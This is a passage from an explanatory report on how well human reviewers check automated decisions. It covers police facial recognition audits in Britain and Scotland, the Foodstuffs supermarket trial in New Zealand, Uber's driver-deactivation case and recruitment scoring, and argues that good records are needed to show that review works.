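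The inspectors say that by the end of 2027, police chiefs should set out what information forces must collect, and officials should make sure it is enough to assess how well the searches work and what they lead to. The Home Office is due to introduce a new national system, with mandatory training, by then. The inspectors also want independent oversight of all police face recognition, and the Home Office had promised an independent watchdog earlier that month.

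Of these changes, better information on outcomes would help reviewers most. Investigators can learn in training that a match is only a lead, but they can't learn how often leads from blurred CCTV turn out to be wrong if their force has never counted. The police chiefs' lead for the database told LBC that work was already under way in the areas the inspectors had highlighted.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

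The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined many of the same problems under data protection law. It audited five forces and published its overall findings in August 2026. In Leicestershire, the ICO looked only at retrospective searches because the force wasn't using live face recognition.

Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO made 107 recommendations across the five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The total doesn't show how serious the problems were, because it combines legal compliance with advice on best practice, and a missing signature could count the same as an untested algorithm.

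Compliance was better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO said police forces needed to improve senior oversight and training, record where images came from and how they used them, and check for inaccuracy and bias. For retrospective searches, it also wanted forces to take images from appropriate sources and delete them on time.

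Part of the difference may be that live deployments are more visible. Each has a van, a commander, a watchlist, and a start and finish time, so it is fairly easy to report on. A retrospective search may involve one detective and one operator at their desks, and the suspect may never learn that it happened. Forces also run hundreds of thousands of these searches a year, in many kinds of investigation.

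However, the audits can't show that live reviewers compare faces better, because data protection auditors mostly check whether the force has suitable procedures and follows them.

The public can learn even less from the published versions. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO's summary of its audit of the South Wales and Gwent forces listed each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but included no specifics. In the forces' response, an officer said the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years. Those claims may be true, but readers couldn't check them against the summary.

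A force can have good reasons to keep some details private, such as a security weakness it hasn't fixed yet, but those reasons don't apply to a recommendation that officers be better trained in comparing faces.

### Two per cent of searches in Scotland

An earlier Scottish review shows how missing records can make it impossible to judge human review. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* describes the review, which Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate published in March 2025. Police Scotland had no figures for false matches, missed matches, or matches that had led to an arrest or a solved case. It audited its general use of the Police National Database, but not its face searches.

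The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that the force made 3,813 searches of the Police National Database and 193 of a separate database of child abuse images in the year to March 2024. These produced 57 and 24 potential matches respectively, or 2% of searches overall.

The commissioner and inspectorate suggested that the technology might not be very useful in most cases, but a low match rate has several possible explanations. The suspects may not have been in the database, or the software may have missed them. Such misses probably happened in at least some cases, because a software fault had made many Scottish custody pictures too small to search. Operators may also have looked carefully at the candidates and rejected nearly all of them, which would be a good sign.

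Police Scotland could have told these explanations apart by recording whether the software returned any candidates and why the operator rejected them. Without those records, the 2% could come from operators correctly rejecting poor candidates or from software that rarely returned any.

### Two people for each alert in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, gave its regulator much better figures. It tried live face recognition in 25 shops in 2024. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, examined the trial as it ran and published his findings in June 2025.

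Foodstuffs required two trained employees to check each alert before anyone acted. Each shop kept its own watchlist, which was meant for people who had engaged in seriously harmful behavior, especially violence. Staff were not allowed to add anyone under 18. An entry could affect customers only in the shop that made it, whereas a Rite Aid entry made in the Bronx could affect customers in Los Angeles.

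The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and the system raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these (69%) as matches and didn't confirm the other 534, so their review changed what happened after many alerts. The average shop received about 70 alerts over the whole trial, or two or three a week, which left staff plenty of time to look at each one.

During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% to reduce false alerts. The commissioner's office described these figures as the likelihood that the images matched, but the results don't fit that. If every alert had been at least 90% likely to be right, no more than about 174 of the 1,742 should have been wrong. Staff declined to confirm 534, about three times as many. Some of those may have been correct, but the percentage was probably a similarity score, and a guard who read it as a probability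 would have trusted the alerts too much.

The two-person check didn't stop every mistake. In April 2024, staff at a New World supermarket in Rotorua wrongly identified Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, as someone the shop had banned, and told her to leave. She said she had tried to prove who she was with identification. Foodstuffs called it human error. That may be accurate, but the system had flagged her, and the human check was meant to catch that kind of error.

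The commissioner reported that the group reviewed and improved its processes after misidentifications and other errors. He concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. He considered the system highly intrusive because it scanned everyone, but found that the safeguards, including the two-person check and the higher threshold, reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level.

He didn't approve the technology unconditionally. Developers overseas had not trained it on New Zealand's population, so he couldn't be completely confident that Foodstuffs had dealt with possible bias against Māori and Pacific people. He expected Foodstuffs to monitor whether skin tone affected the system's accuracy and how staff responded.

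An accurate error rate for the software could still hide a problem in the review. Suppose the system sends 100 false alerts on Māori customers and 100 on white customers. If staff wrongly confirm ten of the first group and five of the second, Māori customers face twice as many mistaken confrontations, even though the software produced the same number of false alerts for both groups. Foodstuffs can detect this only if it records what reviewers decided on each alert as well as the number of alerts.

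The 69% also can't show how accurate the staff were, because false matches that fooled both employees would count as confirmed.

### Uber's fraud team

Uber also had two people check its software's fraud alerts. The company had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after these alerts. The drivers went to court in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters, to find out how it had made the decisions. Under the EU's data protection law, they were entitled to more information if the decisions were solely automated.

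Uber answered that a specialist team had investigated the flags, and that two members had to agree before it closed an account. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept it when it ruled in April 2023.

The appeal judges looked for evidence that Uber's reviewers had done more than approve what the software suggested. Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications or level of knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. On this evidence, the court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated.

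The reviewers' failure to talk to drivers was especially damaging. Suppose the software flags a driver for an unusually long route. Two reviewers can look at the same map and agree that it looks suspicious, but only the driver may know that the police had closed a road. Unless the reviewers ask him, they have only the data that caused the flag. He might lie, but they can check his answer.

The court ordered Uber to give drivers meaningful information about how the automated decisions worked, but it didn't decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Uber was slow to comply, and later in 2023 a Dutch court held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

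Uber might have had a good process, and could have shown this by producing anonymised case notes, a description of the reviewers' training, or the number of flags they had rejected. Some companies worry that such details would help fraudsters avoid detection. That is a reasonable concern about the software's rules, but a weaker reason for withholding the reviewers' qualifications.

### Low scores in recruitment

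In 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office found that some recruiters gave real thought to candidates whom the software had scored highly, but rejected low-scoring ones after little more than a glance at the score.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the software gives 100 of them high scores. A recruiter spends ten minutes on each of the 100 and two seconds on each of the others. She works for just over 17 hours, and her notes on the successful candidates may be excellent. The employer could honestly say that people review applications. But if the software wrongly gave a qualified applicant a low score, the recruiter almost certainly won't notice.

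The average time per application would be about a minute, which looks respectable, but no application was reviewed for about that long. An auditor has to separate the results by score and by decision to see that 900 people received no real review.

Recruiters understandably work this way because they can't spend ten minutes on everybody, and the employer may have bought the software to reduce their workload. The employer could instead ask them to read a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores. If they would have interviewed one in ten of those applicants, the software is rejecting about 90 promising people out of 900, and the employer needs to change either the software or the cutoff. If they would have interviewed almost nobody, that is at least some evidence that the low scores are reasonable. Low-scoring applicants outside the sample would still not have had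 an individual review, so the employer would not satisfy a law that requires one.

### Which evidence decided the cases

The FTC had the strongest direct evidence that alerts were wrong, because one person can't be in New York and California at the same time. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's ability to compare faces, but it exists only where a system covers distant places, and it would miss a lookalike who lives nearby. The FTC also needed the employees' recorded actions to show that the alerts had harmed people.

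Missing records mattered in nearly every case, but the consequences differed. Rite Aid had not measured how often its alerts were false, and the FTC treated that as a reason the company should not have acted on them. Uber could not show who its reviewers were or what they knew, so the court refused to count their work as real human involvement. Because British police lacked records, the inspectors could not be certain whether bias had caused wrongful arrests. The Scottish reviewers could not judge reliability at all, and the searches continued.

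The difference arises mainly because Rite Aid and Uber needed evidence to justify their decisions, while the inspectors had to find evidence of harm in files that forces often hadn't kept. When inspectors have to prove harm, an organisation with poor records can have fewer proven mistakes than a careful one. The British government's promised law could avoid this by requiring a force to show that its review works before it relies on a match.

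Training records and written policies helped explain why reviews failed, but they were less useful for ruling out failure. Rite Aid's training omitted face comparison, which helps explain why its employees were poor reviewers. But Foodstuffs used trained staff and its review still failed in Te Ani Solomon's case, and some British investigators didn't seek the corroboration that police policy required.

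Foodstuffs had the best evidence in favour of its review. Its staff declined to confirm nearly a third of alerts, and the commissioner could see that the group had changed its threshold and processes in response to mistakes. But he could not tell from those figures how many of the 1,208 confirmed matches were wrong. Foodstuffs would have needed seeded alerts or follow-up checks on a random sample to find out.
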